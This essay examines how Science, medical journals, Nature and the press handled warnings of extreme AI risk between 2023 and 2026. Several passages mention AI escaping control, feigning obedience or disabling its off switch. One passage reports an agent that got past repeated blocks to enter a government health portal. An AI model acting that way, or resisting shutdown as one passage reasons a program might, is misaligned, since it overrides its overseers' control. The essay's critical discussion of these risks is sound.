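"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper described this as comparable to their spending on AI capabilities, although a company that spent exactly one-third would still have twice as much for the rest of its AI research and development.

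The figure means little without a definition of what counts towards it. Training on human feedback makes a chatbot both less offensive and easier to sell, so a company could classify the work as either safety or product development. The preprint's list of research problems was almost entirely technical. It covered oversight of systems that produce false but persuasive answers, reliable behaviour in unfamiliar situations, understanding of how models work inside, better tests for dangerous abilities, and failures such as feigned obedience that researchers had so far only theorised about. Much of the money could therefore have gone to the agenda that Lazar and Nelson considered inadequate.

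The 2024 paper proposed stricter government measures for more dangerous systems, as the table shows. It called for regulators to avoid burdening academic research and small, predictable models.

| AI systems | What governments should do, according to the preprint |
|---|---|
| Advanced models, especially at the frontier | Require registration and reports of incidents, protect whistleblowers, monitor development and the use of supercomputers, and test models before release |
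| Models with hazardous abilities | Set safety standards that depend on what a model can do, and hold developers liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented |
| Exceptionally capable future models, such as those that could evade human control | Be ready to license their development, pause it if worrying abilities appear, restrict access, and require security that can withstand state hackers |

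The paper recommended that companies make "if-then commitments" until such rules existed. A company would say in advance which safety measures it would take if tests found a particular ability in its models, and outsiders would examine the promise. Such commitments don't require agreement on when dangerous systems will arrive, a question that had divided Hinton from Lazar and his co-authors in May. Someone who expects no such ability for decades loses little by promising to act if it appears.

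The demand for licences was the most controversial. Some developers argued in TIME, in effect, that only large companies could afford them. Bengio called this "completely false", because licences would apply only to companies building the largest and most capable models. Russell pointed out that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies, yet tens of thousands of cafes and restaurants open every year. Bengio's answer is better, since a company that can afford a billion-dollar supercomputer can probably afford a licence. But neither answer removes the suspicion that leading companies would help write the rules. Bengio recognised a version of this danger, that companies might use their influence to make the law too weak.

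Holz's article gives the proposals on reporting and access more support than they had in 2023. He credited the three companies for disclosing the incidents, but noted that nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified them. A duty to report would not solve this by itself, because a regulator would also need enough access to check the reports.

### What changed before the paper reached print

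By May 2024 the paper had a 25th author, the computer scientist Trevor Darrell, and the word "extreme" in its title. Kahneman had died two months earlier. The preprint said that governments must be prepared to pause the development of exceptionally capable systems, and later versions changed "pause" to "halt". "Halt" sounds tougher, but the practical difference may be small because the preprint's pause was already meant to last until adequate protections were ready.

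The criticism of governments also changed between the two versions. "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", the October 2023 preprint, said that AI had no governance framework comparable to those for medicines or nuclear energy. The Bletchley Declaration, President Biden's executive order and progress on the European Union's AI Act followed. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", the 2024 paper in Science, acknowledged these promising first steps but said that existing initiatives could not prevent misuse and recklessness, and barely dealt with autonomous systems. It also drew more on other dangerous technologies, citing guidance on safety cases for air navigation and medical pumps. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

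"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" added an item on "inclusive AI development" to the research priorities in its earlier draft. This brought the paper closer to Lazar and Nelson's position, though there is no sign that their editorial prompted the change. The paper still called itself a consensus paper, but it now acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on exactly how extreme risks arise or how to manage them.

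### What publication says about the journal

Under *Science*'s rule on signed articles, neither the guest editorial nor the paper commits the journal to a position on extinction. A university catalogue lists the paper, by Bengio and colleagues, as peer-reviewed and records 232 citations. Reviewers can assess whether the claims have support and whether the recommendations follow from them, but their approval would not establish that the forecast is true. The citation count does not measure agreement, since it includes any citations by critics.

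A month before the paper, the editors had also published "Regulating advanced artificial agents", whose five authors included Bengio, Hadfield and Russell. In October 2025 they ran an editorial against the movement to develop AI without restraint, *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025). It notes that members of the movement often dismiss existential risk and see technological stagnation as the greater danger. It proposes instead AI that is fairer, more sustainable and democratically accountable, an emphasis closer to Lazar and Nelson's than to Bengio's.

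Another guest editorial, in June 2026, came closer to the subject of control. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a computer scientist in Lausanne, warned that AI was beginning to understand people better than people understood it. They gave three reasons, according to *《科学》杂志刊发社论称* (Liu, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. AI increasingly helps design other AI in ways people cannot follow, AI systems talk to each other in ways that may drift from human language and reasoning, and they learn about people's fears and desires through constant contact with users. Horvitz and West thought that people had to monitor the systems' behaviour and also notice how AI was changing their own goals and judgement.

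Nobody could infer Science's editorial position from these articles. The articles give priority to different problems, and the editors may have chosen them partly for that reason. But editors who believed that discussing extreme risks was itself the problem would have been unlikely to choose them.

### Holden Thorp on AI and scientific papers

Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief, comes closest to speaking for *Science*. His first editorial of 2026, "Resisting AI slop", is about scientific work, and "slop" means poor material produced in bulk with AI. De Miguel and Breindl (2026) reported in *Top and slop* that Thorp thought AI would let scientists do more if they chose the right uses for it. He warned them not to be "swept up by the hype surrounding every AI product".

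Thorp explained his scepticism in a blog post, *Hating and loving AI in 2026*. During his 30 years of managing universities and a journal, he wrote, salespeople had promised that online courses, accounting software and electronic health records would save money and labour. He found these promises half right each time. The new systems let people do more, but some cost hundreds of millions of dollars and required extra staff. *Science* now uses AI to detect altered images and to check that papers come with their data. This improves the papers, he wrote, but the journal has to pay for the software and for people to examine what it finds.

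Thorp returned to the subject on 16 July 2026 in *AI in scientific publishing*. Its subtitle, "Slower, worse, and more expensive", reverses a NASA administrator's slogan from the 1990s, "faster, better, and cheaper". Thorp compared AI enthusiasts' promises of abundance and leisure with the ideas of Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer who encouraged companies to watch their employees closely and make them work harder. He argued that AI had created more work in publishing, because people had to check AI-generated papers rigorously, which delayed everything else.

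Zhao Bin of Fudan University in Shanghai published a ten-point rebuttal a week later. In Huxiu's *AI在科学出版中并非更慢更差更贵* (2026), Zhao accepted that invented references and extra checking were real problems, but argued that Thorp had mistaken early faults for permanent ones, since Wikipedia and preprint servers had also looked unreliable at first. Zhao blamed bad papers on the pressure on academics to publish, which produced them long before AI did, and complained that Thorp had counted the work of checking but not the work that AI saves in research.

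Thorp is well placed to know what checking costs, since he has to ask for the money. His examples of disappointing software are a weaker guide to later AI, which may take over some of the checking that earlier systems left to people. Zhao's complaint about the pressure to publish doesn't solve Thorp's practical problem, because editors have to deal with the papers they receive, whatever led people to write them.

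Thorp has no known editorial on catastrophic risk from AI.

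## Medical journals: a call to halt AGI and a joint editorial on nuclear war

On 9 May 2023, three weeks before the extinction statement, *BMJ Global Health*, a sister journal of *The BMJ*, published *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, by Federspiel, Mitchell and three colleagues (2023). They accepted that AI could be useful in healthcare but were more worried about its effects on politics, war and work, all of which influence people's health.

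They began with narrow AI, which performs particular tasks such as recognising faces, and described three threats from its misuse. BMJ Group's announcement, *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*, gives their examples. One threat is manipulation and control, since AI can sort huge collections of personal data and help governments watch whole populations. They counted at least 75 countries besides China that were expanding AI surveillance. They also said that AI had helped to subvert elections in Kenya, the United States and France. This is a strong claim, since a campaign can use such tools without changing the result.

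Weapons are another threat. Small drones that choose their own targets would be cheap to produce and could kill "at an industrial scale". The last threat is unemployment, with forecasts of tens to hundreds of millions of jobs lost within a decade. The link between unemployment and bad health was well supported, but such a wide range shows how little anyone knew about how many jobs would be lost. Calling this misuse is also odd, since employers often buy automation to replace workers.

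The authors then made a separate argument about self-improving AGI, which was still hypothetical. In Advisory Board's (2023) summary, such a machine might learn to get round the limits people had set and develop its own purposes. If connected to the internet, vehicles, robots and weapons, it could harm or subjugate people, "whether deliberately or not". The authors wrote that this possibility was real and "has to be considered", a much weaker claim than calling it likely. Unlike *Nature*'s editors seven weeks later, they did not make readers choose between this danger and the harms of existing AI.

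They wanted governments to prohibit some types and uses of AI, and they repeated other people's calls for a moratorium on developing self-improving AGI. Such a moratorium would need to define self-improvement, because AI was already helping programmers build AI and regulators would have to decide how much of that help to allow.

### Doctors against nuclear war

According to the anti-nuclear website Nukewatch, two of Federspiel's co-authors on the article were leaders of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW): Ruth Mitchell, who chaired its board, and Carlos Umaña, a co-president. American and Soviet doctors founded the group in 1980, arguing that doctors had to help prevent nuclear war because medicine could do almost nothing for its victims.

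The five authors approached AI in much the same way. They warned against an arms race and asked for international agreement. One of them, David McCoy, told the Australian broadcaster SBS, "We really need an international treaty" (*AI poses serious risks to global health and safety, doctors warn*). Their experience was relevant to campaigning and to the health effects of weapons and unemployment, but it gave them no special insight into whether a machine could escape human control.

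They based their appeal on the precautionary principle. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics is the precautionary principle helpful* explains that the principle has no single accepted definition, and that its most controversial feature is that it reverses the burden of proof. Under the principle, a company that wants to build a factory beside a fragile wetland has to show that the factory is safe, whereas regulators once had to show that it was dangerous before they could restrict it. The Wingspread Declaration, a well-known version from the 1990s, calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even before scientists have fully established cause and effect.

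Huw Price reached a similar conclusion about AI, but his rule takes account of how bad the possible disaster is. The Wingspread version covers any threat of harm, so it is open to an objection from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He pointed out that precautions carry risks too, so a strict version of the principle would forbid both action and inaction. A ban on medical AI, for example, could lead to the deaths of patients whose tumours the AI would have found. A moratorium on self-improving AGI alone avoids much of this problem, because hospitals could keep using and improving their diagnostic programs, but it would still delay whatever benefits AGI might bring.

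The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected to precautionary regulation of language models in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) and recommended rules for specific applications instead of general ones. Such rules would suit a program that gives medical advice, since regulators can study its mistakes and correct them. They would be poorly suited to loss of control, which could begin in any application and might leave nobody able to correct it.

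### A narrow demand and wide headlines

BMJ Group announced a call for a halt to "AI R&D", and the first sentence of its announcement mentioned a moratorium on "AI research". The article's abstract proposes a moratorium only on self-improving AGI. A hospital testing software that reads X-rays would have to stop under the publisher's wording but not under the abstract's.

The publisher was more careful about attribution, crediting the warnings to the authors throughout. In its notes for journalists, it labelled the article "Analysis; Opinion" and said that outside experts had reviewed it. Most news outlets also credited the doctors. Axios' *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023) did so in its headline and mentioned IPPNW. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI may pose 'existential threat,' physicians warn in BMJ* named the BMJ instead of BMJ Global Health, where the article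 appeared.

Journalists had more trouble identifying the type of article. The Irish Times' *AI poses risk to health of millions and could cause social division* called it an open letter, KFF Health News' *Doctors, Experts Say AI Is Threat To Humanity, Should Be Regulated* a letter, and SBS a study. They also described its demand differently. Becker's and the Taipei Times (2023) correctly reported that it concerned AGI, but SBS wrote that AI development needed to pause, and Firstpost's *Threat To Humanity* reported a call for a "ban on AI". Readers of these reports could probably tell that the view was the authors' and not the journal's, but they might have badly misunderstood it.

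The publisher had no policy of promoting such warnings either. In 2024 it also published a paper by Jecker and her co-authors that supported the distraction hypothesis.

### An appeal from the editors themselves

In early August 2023, three months after the AI article, leading medical editors jointly endorsed a warning about nuclear war and human survival. *Reducing the risks of Nuclear War* (2023) had 19 authors. Fourteen were editors-in-chief, including those of *The BMJ*, *The Lancet*, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Three others were past presidents of IPPNW.

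The joint editorial on nuclear war fell between an unsigned editorial and an ordinary guest editorial. Its named authors wrote "As editors of health and medical journals worldwide", but most of the journals that printed it had no editor among them. Outside experts reviewed the AI article before publication but not the editorial, so peer review evidently has little to do with how strongly a journal stands behind a text.

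The authors first explained what a nuclear war might do. If countries used 250 of the world's roughly 13,000 weapons, they could kill 120 million people outright and cause a famine that endangered two billion. A large war between the United States and Russia might kill 200 million in the near term. Smoke could then block sunlight and ruin harvests, killing five to six billion people. The authors asked health professionals to support three immediate steps by nuclear-armed states and their allies:

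- They should promise never to use nuclear weapons first.
- They should take their weapons off hair-trigger alert.
- They should urge every country in a current conflict to pledge not to use nuclear weapons in it.

The editorial's longer-term aim was to abolish nuclear weapons through a verifiable agreement with a deadline. It could appeal to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, whose 190 members had already promised to negotiate disarmament, and to a 2017 treaty that bans the weapons completely.

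In *Editorial on Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War* (2023), Chris Zielinski of the World Association of Medical Editors described how the joint editorial was organised. IPPNW had the idea, the association endorsed it, and the best-known journals published first, with more than 100 others to follow over three months. *Medical journals issue urgent call for elimination of nuclear weapons* (2023), IPPNW's own announcement, said that the release coincided with the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima and a meeting on the non-proliferation treaty. The meeting gave the organisers a specific audience for the editorial.

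They used the method again in May 2025. According to *Editorial on nuclear weapons and WHO's mandate* (2025) by HIFA, an online health information network, 134 journals published an editorial asking governments to let the World Health Organization resume its work on nuclear war, which it had dropped in 2020. The World Health Assembly agreed by 86 votes to 14, and HIFA credited the editorial with contributing to this. But the editorial may have played only a small part. *We need to end nuclear weapons, before they end us* (2025), by the organisers Zielinski, Haines and Ruff, describes more than a year of lobbying by IPPNW and several countries.

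BMJ Group's *End nuclear weapons, before they end us, warn experts* began by saying that the company "has joined" other health journal publishers in the appeal. BMJ Group had not used such language about the AI article. The joint editorial, Abbasi, Ali and colleagues' *Ending nuclear weapons, before they end us* (2025), made one request about AI, that it should never be able to trigger a nuclear launch. Umaña was among the editorial's authors.

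### Why was there no such editorial on AI?

Medical editors are not known to have published a joint editorial on the risk of extinction from AI, and no editor has publicly explained why.

Experts disagree more about AI than about nuclear war. Everyone accepts that nuclear weapons exist and that a large nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but many researchers doubt that AI could ever take control from people. Still, the editors didn't need agreement about extinction to write about nuclear war. Their worst estimate would leave two or three billion people alive, and they gave no probability that a war would happen. They could have written about AI in the same way, as something with a small but unknown chance of going terribly wrong, though even that would have relied on forecasts of future systems.

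Past harm probably matters too. Doctors treated people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they can describe burns and radiation sickness with authority. Medical editors have no similar expertise on self-improving machines. By 2023, doctors had seen a different kind of harm from AI. The AI article, for example, described an AI-driven device that overestimated blood oxygen levels in patients with darker skin, so that they received too little treatment. An example like this justifies better testing, but it provides little evidence about the risk of extinction.

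The treaties made the nuclear editorial easier to write, because the editors could ask governments to do what most had already promised. There was no such treaty for AI, though editors might reasonably have thought that the lack of one made an appeal more urgent.

The last explanation is that IPPNW had spent four decades building a network of doctors, and nothing comparable existed for AI. This is less convincing because two of the AI article's authors were leaders of the organisation that launched the nuclear editorial three months later, so they knew people who could approach the editors. Nobody has said whether they tried.

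Comparing nuclear war with AI cannot show which explanation is right, because nuclear war had all four advantages and AI had none of them to the same degree. Climate change, the subject of a joint editorial in more than 200 health journals in 2021, doesn't settle the question either, because it also had broad scientific agreement, visible harm, treaties and organised doctors. Editors may simply have been less willing to oppose AI because, unlike nuclear weapons, it has uses in medicine.

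### Medical journals in 2025 and 2026

Medical editors wrote about AI in the following years, but mainly about its present effects on health. In March 2026, *eClinicalMedicine*, a *Lancet* group journal, published an editorial on chatbots' medical advice. An extract in HIFA's *eClinicalMedicine* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. Editors also organised another joint editorial in more than 20 journals, which the Sax Institute's *Global journal editors unite to safeguard the integrity of health information* describes as being about misinformation and trust in health advice.

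Individual doctors gave their own views on the larger danger. Armitage (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health*, complained that AGI had received far less attention than the faults of existing medical AI. *Artificial general intelligence a risk to human health and humanity*, an opinion piece on the *British Journal of General Practice*'s website, BJGP Life, claimed that a superintelligent system "would almost certainly disable its own 'off switch'". That is much more confident than the 2023 article, and nobody has the evidence to justify "almost certainly". In July 2026 *Family Medicine* published Huntington's (2026) review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

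In September 2026 Armitage, a British general practitioner, and two other doctors founded a professional network called Physicians for AI Safety. *Physicians for AI Safety* (2026) introduced it the next month. The founders ask doctors and medical students to sign a single sentence that ranks preventing "severe harm from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The sentence closely follows the extinction statement but replaces "the risk of extinction" with "severe harm". A doctor worried only about unsafe chatbots could also sign it, so a long list of signatures would not show how many doctors fear extinction.

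The founders cited IPPNW and the climate editorial as precedents. They also described a recent incident in which an OpenAI agent, assigned to research public medical spending, got around repeated blocks and entered an Australian government health portal. The incident is good evidence that developers cannot always control their agents, but it does not come close to showing that AI could defeat humanity.

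Deaton (2026), in *Physicians For AI Safety*, reproduced a letter in which Armitage said that Ira Helfand had signed. Helfand is one of the IPPNW presidents who wrote the 2023 nuclear editorial, so the two networks now overlap. Deaton also wrote that six prominent physician organisations had joined the statement. This looks like a mix-up with the American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026). Six organisations issued that statement, on AI in healthcare, on 1 October.

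The most prominent medical warning came ten days later, from a *Lancet* Commission. The journal convenes these groups of outside experts, but their findings are their own. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reported that 35 experts, led by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle, had assessed 17 threats to health. They put two that might cause human extinction before 2100 in a separate category: nuclear conflict followed by famine, and the malicious use of AI, particularly to make biological weapons. They considered both unlikely. The experts described misuse of AI, so the report gives little support to the 2023 warning about AGI with purposes of its own.

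The Commission estimated that malicious AI could cause the loss of about 10.4 billion years of healthy life by 2100, and nuclear conflict about 9.35 billion. Both figures are too small to describe extinction. If eight billion people each lost 30 healthy years, the total would be 240 billion, more than 20 times either estimate. The estimates must refer to smaller disasters or include a discount for low probability. Even so, ifeng ran a headline saying that AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity, which does not follow from an 11% difference in lost years.

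That headline also credited the warning to *The Lancet*, as did the Russian government newspaper Российская газета in *Lancet предупредил о риске вымирания человечества из-за ИИ* (2026) ("Lancet warned of the risk of human extinction because of AI"). *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) credited experts, and *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) credited doctors. The writer on ifeng would have laughed off the same warning from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but found it frightening because it came from *The Lancet*. *The Lancet*'s editors are not known to have written an editorial of their own on the subject.

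## Nature's editorials on powerful AI from 2024 to 2026

*Nature*'s editors, unlike those of *The Lancet*, continued to write about AI's dangers in their journal's name. About eighteen months after telling people to stop talking about AI doomsday, they published an unsigned editorial on machines as intelligent as people, a subject that had been part of the doomsday discussion.

Nature published *More-powerful AI is coming. Academia and industry must oversee it* on 12 December 2024, in response to companies' pursuit of AGI. In the subheading, the editors wrote that the safest and best results would come if academic and industry scientists oversaw the work together. Academica's *Academia must be involved in development of AGI*, a summary in a Canadian digest of higher-education news, says they also gave examples of university teams working on questions relevant to AGI. One team was at the Université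 de Montréal, where Yoshua Bengio is a professor, though Academica does not name the researchers. The editors ended by asking academics, AI companies, governments and research funders to work together, because "humanity needs to bring all knowledge to bear" on making AI robust and reducing its risks.

Academica mentions no particular risk. A robust system keeps working properly in unfamiliar conditions, which matters for a program that reads X-rays as well as for a machine that might escape control.

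The editors had thought the debate too narrow in 2023, and bringing in academics is one way to widen it. But they had also wanted a place for communities that AI had harmed, and Academica's summary lists four groups without including any such community. The editors had also been suspicious of the companies' interests, but now they wanted company scientists to be joint overseers.

Joint oversight is difficult because the two sides have unequal power. A company's scientists can examine its unreleased models, but they work for the people who decide whether to release them. University scientists are independent but see only what the company shows them. If they concluded that a model was too dangerous to finish, the company could still finish it unless a government had given the scientists the power to stop the work.

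### Making companies publish

In July 2025 the editors took up part of this problem, asking whether big technology companies could learn from drug companies. According to the Japanese contents page for that issue, Nature's *Volume 643 Number 8070* (2025), they wanted the industry to consider a system requiring it to publish its research results. A drug company that can choose which trials to publish can hide the ones in which its drug failed, and an AI company has the same temptation with its safety tests. But drug regulators can refuse to approve a medicine if the evidence is incomplete. Most AI companies needed no approval to release a model in 2025, so a duty to publish would have needed some other penalty to enforce it.

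In September the editors invited companies to submit their models to peer review. The occasion was *Nature*'s publication of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese system and, according to the journal's *Volume 645 Number 8081* (2025), the first major large language model to pass peer review at an academic journal. The editors called this a welcome step towards transparency, though they had an interest in saying so because the review was their own journal's.

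DeepSeek had released the model in January, eight months before the paper came out. The reviewers could make the company explain its methods better, but they could not have kept a dangerous model from the public. Review after release is good enough for checking a claim about performance. Preventing loss of control would require a check before anyone depended on the system or gave it the means to copy itself.

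### China's proposal for a world body

In December 2025 the editors supported a Chinese plan for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which would coordinate AI regulation internationally. In the passages of Nature's *China is leading the world on AI governance* (2025) that the news digest Briefly reprinted, they called such a body "in all countries' interests" and said that governments should "get on board". In the headline they asked other countries only to "engage", which is a smaller request because a government can join the talks to change the plan and still refuse membership.

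The editors wrote that AI could worsen inequality, help criminals and spread misinformation, and that AI models "do not fully understand the world, and can fail in unpredictable ways". They added that some prominent researchers "even argue that superintelligent AI could one day destroy humanity". Superintelligent AI would be far more capable than any person.

The editorials criticized the United States, which had no national AI regulation, only a patchwork of state laws, and mostly expected companies to police themselves while they competed relentlessly. This is a good reason to want international rules, because a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind. It is also a reason to doubt that WAICO could supply them, because the rules would have to bind American companies, and a body proposed by their government's main rival was unlikely to achieve that.

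China went ahead, and 29 countries, including Pakistan, Russia, Malaysia and Indonesia, became founding signatories on 16 July 2026, according to The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive*, a commentary from an Australian security think tank. None of those four countries is home to a leading AI company. The Strategist called the signing "an impressive achievement for China" but noted that China's efforts at global governance in other fields had not always succeeded. It also warned democracies against letting China export AI as successfully as it exports 5G equipment and smart cars.

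Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), an analysis from a London think tank on international affairs, describes the organisation as part of China's bid to set the rules. On this account, China is courting Global South countries so that they will help it shape international norms. China's AI models make the offer attractive. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Vals Index, a comparison of AI models, behind two Anthropic models, and cost much less to run than the leading American systems. It is also open-weight, so anyone can download and modify it.

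A country can want both influence and safety, so none of this shows that the editors are wrong. But it matters for the most severe risks. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or stop them from removing its safeguards. A regulator worried about catastrophe would have to decide early whether companies may release their most capable models for download. China's advantage depends partly on such releases, so an organisation it founded may be slow to restrict them.

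### "The year the world comes together"

The next editorial followed within weeks, to mark the new year. Nature titled it "Let 2026 be the year the world comes together for AI safety" online and, more insistently, *This must be the year the world comes together on AI safety* (2026) in print. The editors expected further advances in AI that year and, if the trend continued, more laws about it.

They opened with figures from Stanford University's AI Index. Countries had passed at least 30 AI-related laws in 2023 and another 40 in 2024. American states passed 82 AI-related bills in 2024, so the worldwide totals evidently leave out state laws. Lawmakers had been busiest in East Asia and the Pacific, Europe and some American states. Poorer countries, many of which China hoped to win over, had done relatively little. The US federal government, by contrast, was cancelling work on AI policy and challenging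 the states' laws.

A count of laws is a poor measure of safety, because a law that funds AI research may count as much as one that restricts dangerous models. The figures do show that the editors' 2023 request for legal frameworks had become fairly ordinary. By 2026 they were asking for agreement between countries, which is harder to achieve. In the opening they named no specific danger that this agreement should prevent. The word "safety" in the title doesn't identify one either, since people use it for anything from biased software to human extinction.

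### The rest of 2026

Two Nature editorials in spring 2026 were about AI in research. In March, Nature's *Volume 651 Number 8107* (2026) included a paper on "The AI Scientist", a system for automating research, and the editors asked institutions, funders and publishers to respond to such systems. In May, AI agents had just sped up drug discovery dramatically, according to the summary in *Volume 653 Number 8115* (2026). The editors argued in "Why AI cannot do good science without humans" that people were still essential for forming hypotheses, running experiments and checking for hallucinations, false statements a model presents as fact.

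The May editorial is the best evidence of what the editors thought about existing AI. They believed that AI cannot do good science unaided, so they presumably did not believe that it had reached human level, as four academics had claimed in the journal's Comment pages that year. But it was risky to say "cannot". By late November, Nature's *Volume 659 Number 8142* (2026) included a paper on an AI system that operates laboratory equipment and carries out multi-stage molecular biology experiments with limited human help. Carrying out experiments was one of the three jobs that the editors had reserved for people six months earlier.

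Nature's *How to manage AI risks while reaping the benefits* (2026) appeared on 25 August, with a line under the headline that credits Europe's lawmakers with "a lot of the heavy lifting" on regulation. The subject and tone would suit an editorial, but the online listing gives neither an author nor an article type. The identification number doesn't show the type either, because *Nature* numbers its editorials, news stories and features in the same series. An outside author could have written the article, so it should not count as the journal's view.

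*Nature* is not known to have published an editorial on AI risk between September and early December 2026. In early October, the two editorials in Nature's *Volume 658 Number 8135* (2026) were about laboratory-grown brain tissue and research during crises. The two in late November were about HIV and the COP31 climate summit. About fourteen weekly issues appeared in this period, so one of the others could have carried an editorial on AI. The journal's reporters kept writing about AI, covering AI agents that pestered researchers for money and mathematicians who expected to hand most of their work to machines. In April, they had also published a feature on the debate over AI and human extinction.

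### Did the editors change their minds?

The table compares the three editorials on powerful AI with the one from June 2023.

| Editorial | Extinction | Human-level or more capable AI | Present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Rejected as a subject; "fearmongering" | An "all-powerful machine" whose image helps companies | Should replace talk of doomsday |
| December 2024 | Absent from the headline, the line below it and Academica's summary | A goal of AI companies that scientists should oversee | Not ranked against other risks in the same texts |
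| December 2025 | Mentioned as the view of "some prominent researchers" | Part of those researchers' argument | Listed first, in the journal's own voice |
| January 2026 | Absent from the title and opening | Not mentioned there, though the editors expect further advances | Not ranked against other risks there |

In 2025 the editors reported the possibility of extinction as other people's opinion. If they had come to think it a serious possibility, they could have said so themselves, just as they had refused in 2016 to rule out loss of control. The word "even" also marks extinction as the most extreme claim on the list. The editors' own remark that AI fails in unpredictable ways supports one premise of the loss-of-control argument, but a system can be unpredictable without being able to resist correction.

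The editors' view of AGI is a little clearer. In December 2024 they treated AGI, the companies' goal, as something to oversee in advance, which makes sense only if the companies might make progress towards it. The May 2026 editorial suggests that existing systems fall well short of AGI, which is compatible with that position. The position does not commit the editors to a date for AGI, or to the view that it would be dangerous enough to threaten humanity.

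The editors' demand for regulation hardly changed between 2023, when they worried about competition between nations and wanted national laws, and 2025, when they worried about competition between companies and wanted an international regulator. We also can't tell from this demand how dangerous they think AI is, because they seem to recommend international oversight and wide participation for many kinds of contested research. In October 2026 they also called for both in the case of brain organoids, small pieces of tissue that scientists grow to study disease, which nobody expects to cause human extinction.

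The available text therefore favors the second reading, that *Nature* kept demanding regulation but changed its vocabulary. But the editors' argument changed too. In 2023 they claimed that talk of all-powerful AI weakened the case for regulating the industry. In 2025 they listed the extinction warning among the reasons for having a regulator, though inequality, crime and misinformation would have been reason enough. They also called the people who gave the warning "prominent researchers", where in 2023 they had described them as executives and technologists, and so conceded that some of them have relevant expertise.

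One sentence is not much evidence, and the writer may have included it only to make the list complete. Nature's editors are not known to have withdrawn the 2023 editorial or explained the difference. Still, the sentence goes against their earlier advice. It also meets part of Huw Price's objection, because readers learn from it that the danger might exist and that serious people believe in it. Price would probably still object that the editors didn't ask how likely the destruction of humanity would have to be to deserve more than one sentence.

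## How science writers covered the extinction debate of 2026

In April 2026 *Nature* published a feature by its reporter Elizabeth Gibney, "AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?" The feature is journalism, not a statement of the journal's opinion. Gibney reported on researchers who take the danger seriously, others who doubt it, and the harm that the warnings themselves might do. In June 2023 the editors had told people to stop talking about AI doomsday, whereas Gibney's headline is a question that has to be answered with evidence. Publishing the feature does not mean that the editors had changed their minds, since a journal can report on a debate that its editors find unhelpful.

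Quanta Magazine, which covers science and mathematics, published Gefter's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI?* (2026) the same month. Gefter argued that tales of AI with a will to survive, seize resources and manipulate people reveal more about us than about language models. That may be true of the tales, but people who fear loss of control need not assume that a machine wants to live. A program pursuing almost any goal will fail if someone switches it off, which could be reason enough for it to resist.

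### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Zeteo quoted him as saying that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, the post drew over 110 million views.

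Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted his colleague Samuel Marks, who wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years and that senior employees were generally the most worried. The Nightly's *Anthropic researchers warn AI could ‘kill all humans’ within a decade* quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had called for "extreme caution". Fortune (2026) reported that the singer Sheryl Crow urged her followers to take Coxon seriously.

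Coxon's warning spread much further than Hinton's, although Hinton had been saying much the same since 2023. Another article in Fortune (2026) compared it with earlier departures and pointed to the public mood as a reason. When Hinton left Google, ChatGPT was a few months old and there was no public backlash to help spread his warning. Axios noted that by September 2026 many Americans already resented AI because of jobs, electricity bills and data centres. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore poor evidence that the danger had grown. But AI had also become much better over the previous year at working independently, hacking and speeding up AI research.

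The Associated Press's *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reported on 23 September that several executives had also endorsed slowing AI development for safety reasons. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for a slowdown, and Axios later named Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk among his supporters. Amodei did not want the kind of general pause that the March 2023 letter called for.

### When a warning becomes a date

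The day after the Associated Press report, EditorsCafé, a website for journal editors, published *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026), on how to handle such warnings. Davila Montenegro, a physicist and materials researcher, saw good reasons to investigate catastrophic risks from AI, but he objected to how a sentence like Coxon's changes when people repeat it. Coxon said that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. If a headline writer drops "could", readers see a deadline that nobody has established.

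A forecast first needs a clearly defined event. A major cyberattack, the collapse of institutions and human extinction are different outcomes, and evidence that AI could cause a cyberattack does not by itself establish the probability of extinction. Adding a date makes the claim even stronger. Someone who predicts extinction by 2030 has to argue that, by that date, dangerous abilities will exist, somebody will deploy them, and they will defeat the safeguards and kill everyone.

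Davila Montenegro warned against simply guessing a probability for each step and multiplying. Suppose each of the four steps has an even chance. Multiplying gives

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16, or about 6%.

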